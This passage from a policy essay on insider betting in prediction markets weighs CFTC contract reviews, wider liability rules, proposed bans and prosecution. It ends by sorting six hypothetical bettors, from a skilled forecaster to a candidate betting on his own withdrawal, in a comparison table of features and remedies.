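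Reviewing a contract can also take too long. Under the proposal, the commission must start a review within ten days of a contract's listing and then has 90 days to decide. In May 2026 exchanges listed about 260 contracts a day. Santos traded for less than two weeks, so a full review could easily have outlasted his contract. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* points out that people could trade a contract before the agency rejects it. In January 2025 one exchange refused a request to suspend trading during a review. By June 2026 the commission's current leadership had not begun any reviews under the special power.

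Even a fast and strict rule would cover only registered exchanges. The Maduro contracts traded on Polymarket's original platform, which is now offshore. The CFTC accepts that banning a contract may push bettors to less regulated markets abroad, and would weigh that risk in each review.

### Proposals for wider liability

Others want to make more bettors liable, though they disagree about how many. Mitts and Ofir make the most modest proposal, a rule confirming that Rule 180.1 covers bets on classified plans. Prosecutors already say that it does, so the main benefit would be fair notice. A soldier who had read the rule could no longer claim that the law forbade only disclosing the plans, not betting on them. But the CFTC can't make rules that go beyond its statute, and the new rule would be useless whenever a court decided that the contract was not a swap.

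The House bill's ban on betting while in possession of a secret is defensible for officials, who have agreed to stricter rules as a condition of their jobs. Extending it to the whole public would create the parity rule that European law applies to shares, and the customer who overhears the clerk in a café would commit an offence by betting. Macey and Enriques reject that extension outright but would accept narrower amendments, such as one covering a private person who knowingly trades on a tip that somebody else had no right to give. That amendment would make clear that the clerk's sister commits an offence if he tells her the date and she bets on it knowing he had no right to tell her, but it would not cover the customer in the café.

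Eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, asked the CFTC in April 2026 to prohibit all contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sport. This ban would stop insiders from betting on those subjects on registered exchanges, but it would also stop everyone else and remove most of Kalshi's business. Senators who think the markets are harmful gambling may see that as an advantage, but harmful gambling is a different complaint from insider trading, and the senators would have to make the case for it separately.

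### What is left for prosecutors

Only prosecutors can obtain a warrant for messages, trace money through accounts in other people's names, and deter bettors who cannot pay a fine or have moved their winnings out of reach. A conviction also condemns the conduct, which a fine equal to the profit hardly does.

An employer's sanction and a fine are too weak for the soldier, who is accused of risking the lives of people on the raid. The site manager's case is similar because other people drove across a bridge she had not tested, and a prosecutor could rely on that danger without proving anything about insider trading. The milder remedies appear to be enough for the clerk. Dismissal, the loss of his winnings and a ban from the exchange would leave him worse off than if he had never bet, and nobody has yet shown that clerks who face all three penalties bet anyway.

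If exchanges and employers caught only one in a hundred clerks who traded on inside information, the threat of repaying the profit and losing an account would deter very few. That might strengthen the case for prosecution, but heavier civil penalties would still be the narrower measure to try first. A legislature could set them at several times the profit.

### Six bettors

The four questions are a better way to sort insider bets than the label "insider trading". Six hypothetical bettors show where each argument fails. A statistician builds a better election model than anyone else. A diner overhears two executives discussing a secret product launch. An employee bets on the launch date after seeing it in a confidential file, and a second employee does the same after the company has told its staff that they may. An official bets on a military operation that he helped to plan. A candidate bets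 that he will withdraw from his own race.

The hardest remedy to choose is the one for a candidate who bets on his own race. Suppose he has almost no chance of winning, and a contract on his withdrawal by 1 June trades at 10 cents. With $2,000 he could buy 20,000 contracts, if enough people would sell at that price, and make $18,000 by withdrawing. If he had already decided to withdraw, the bet only transfers money to him from other traders. If he withdraws because of the bet, his donors have paid for a campaign he abandoned for profit, and voters have lost a choice. No outsider can tell which happened, which is a reason to prefer barring him from the market to punishing him afterwards.

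The table's second column gives the feature a prosecutor would most naturally rely on. The next four columns show whether that feature explains the wrong in share trading, is present in the bet, spares ordinary informed betting, and warrants punishment.

| Bettor | Feature | Explains shares? | Present? | Spares ordinary betting? | Warrants punishment? | Fitting remedy | Doubtful step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
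| Better forecaster | knows more than the counterparty | not in American law | yes | no | no | none | treating skill as unfairness |
| Eavesdropper | trades on a secret he had no part in keeping | in Europe, but rarely in America | yes | partly, since it also catches lucky observers | doubtful | an exchange rule and a closed account | finding a wrong where he broke no promise |
| Employee using a secret | breach of duty to the employer | yes | yes | yes | usually not | dismissal, repayment and an exchange ban, with larger fines if these fail | turning a private betrayal into a public wrong |
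| Employee with permission | breach of duty to the employer | yes | no | yes | no | an exchange rule, if customers expect one | whether the employer had the right to give permission |
| Official using classified plans | abuse of public trust that endangers others | partly, as a kind of corruption | yes | yes | yes | prosecution, preferably under laws on secrecy or public office | whether the statute charged covers the bet |
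| Candidate betting on his own withdrawal | outcome control | no | yes | yes | only if he lies or sells his decision | refuse the contract or bar him from it, and fine him if he misleads bettors | proving that the bet changed his decision |
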